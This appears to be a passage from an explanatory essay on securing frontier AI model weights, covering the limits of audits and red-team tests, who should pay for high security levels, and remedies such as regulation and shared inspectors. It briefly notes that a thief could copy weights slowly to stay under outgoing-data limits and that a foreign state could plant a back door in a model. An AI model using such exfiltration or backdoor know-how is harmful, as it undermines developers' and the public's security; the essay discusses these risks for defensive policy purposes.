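### Why outsiders can hardly check

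A company that publishes details to prove its security also helps attackers. A thief who knows the company's limit on outgoing data can copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it, and a list of exceptions to its access rules would be even more useful. Companies therefore have a good reason for secrecy, but a company with poor security would give the same reason, so outsiders cannot judge a company's security from its secrecy.

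The usual way to check a company's security without revealing its details is for an auditor to examine them and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic holds several common certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor checks over a period of months that a company's controls work as described. Such an audit helps guard against carelessness, but it doesn't establish whether a foreign intelligence service could get past the controls.

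Anthropic's current policy also provides for only limited outside review. Once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good. The policy requires a fuller review of the company's risk reports only when a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also ask for a fuller review.

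Under the policy, the reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms if they reveal no confidential details. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and such reviews are so new that the company calls them an experiment.

Review also creates security risks. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees so that someone can object if the public version is misleading. This is a good check on management, but it makes the reports harder to keep secret. Amodei now wants every frontier company to host independent evaluators with employee-like access. They could learn far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but each would be another insider a spy might recruit.

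Test attacks avoid some of this, because the company can report whether the attackers got the weights without explaining how. A few successful defences don't prove much, though. If attackers of a given skill succeed with probability s, the chance that they fail n times in a row is

(1 − s)ⁿ

If such attackers could steal a company's weights in half of their attempts, the company would still pass four quarterly tests in a row about 6 percent of the time. Testers would have to fail about 300 times in a row to establish with 95 percent confidence that their chance of success is below 1 percent, and the result would apply only to attackers no better than they are. The details a skilled team learns while trying to break in are more useful than the final score, but the company can't publish them.

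### Who pays for security

Ladish thought AI companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of a company's budget.

Suppose a company spends $30 billion a year, so that SL5 costs $10 billion and lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 25 to 5 percent. If a theft would cost the company $20 billion, SL5 saves it an average of $4 billion a year, and a manager who thinks only of the company won't buy it. If the theft would also do $100 billion of harm to other people, SL5 prevents an average of $24 billion in total losses a year, more than twice what it costs. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever most of the harm falls on outsiders. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in a model to use in a future war. The back door doesn't reduce the company's profits in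 peacetime, so the company has little reason to look for it.

The companies' growing value changes this calculation somewhat. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was soon worth about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If news of a theft cut that value by 5 percent, shareholders would lose $65 billion. Avoiding a fifth of that risk would be worth $13 billion a year, enough to pay for SL5 in the example. But the shares would fall only if investors learned of the theft, so this incentive depends on the company detecting and disclosing it.

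A company that pays for SL5 may also fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause. Requiring every company to pay would remove this disadvantage, but each would still prefer a cheaper standard than the public needs, so the requirement may not reduce the harm to outsiders.

### Proposed remedies

Public money makes most sense for research that every company could use. Nevo proposes that the government fund research on proving mathematically that large programs lack certain kinds of flaws. Nevo also proposes that it release some of its own methods for making hardware tamper-proof, which no company could buy because the government has been reluctant to share them. Thiergart instead suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

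The obvious objection to public funding is that taxpayers would be protecting the property of some of the richest companies in the world. This objection applies less to shared research or a government-owned data centre than to a direct subsidy. If companies are rewarded for reaching a security level, someone also has to confirm that they have reached it.

Intelligence agencies could provide that confirmation, since they can attack a company as a foreign state would. They also know how to screen staff. Hiring laws limit what an American employer can ask, but Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent, because the government has made special vetting rules for that industry. Ladish objects, mostly on practical grounds, that hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI as well, that government pay is too low for the best engineers, and that bureaucracy is a poor fit for difficult technical work.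 Thiergart thinks the clearance process is too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreign nationals who are hard to replace.

An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software also has a conflict of interest, because it may want to keep the flaw secret for use in its own operations instead of telling the company. Any partnership would need a rule about disclosing such flaws, and the companies would have trouble checking that the agency followed it.

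Regulation could reach companies that would never make voluntary commitments. Anthropic has proposed federal rules that include security requirements for weights, penalties for false statements and a duty to report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A rating system would help assign evaluators to companies, to stop them from shopping for a lenient one. In his November essay, Amodei goes further and proposes letting regulators block the training of models as well as their release.

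Some critics doubt that a bill drafted by a company would be strict enough. thezvi concluded that a draft Anthropic gave to Congress was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation. Like other outsiders, a regulator can easily check that a company has a policy, but it is hard to check whether the policy would stop a spy. National rules also don't bind foreign developers. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind, which would leave American companies room for some delay but not an unlimited one.

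Joint commitments would address the race among developers directly, without waiting for legislation. Anthropic has promised to follow parts of its advice to the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It has also suggested that companies under a credible shared safety regime would not need to defend their weights against one another, which would save some money.

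Such a promise is weak because it depends on knowing how secure the other companies are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions hold and will have to use its judgement. Each company can then wait for evidence of its rivals' security, which the rivals have good reasons not to publish. Inspectors whom all the companies trusted could solve this by confirming in private that everyone had met the agreed level. It would probably be most useful for the companies to agree on the inspectors first, because without them nobody outside could check an agreement on SL4 or SL5.
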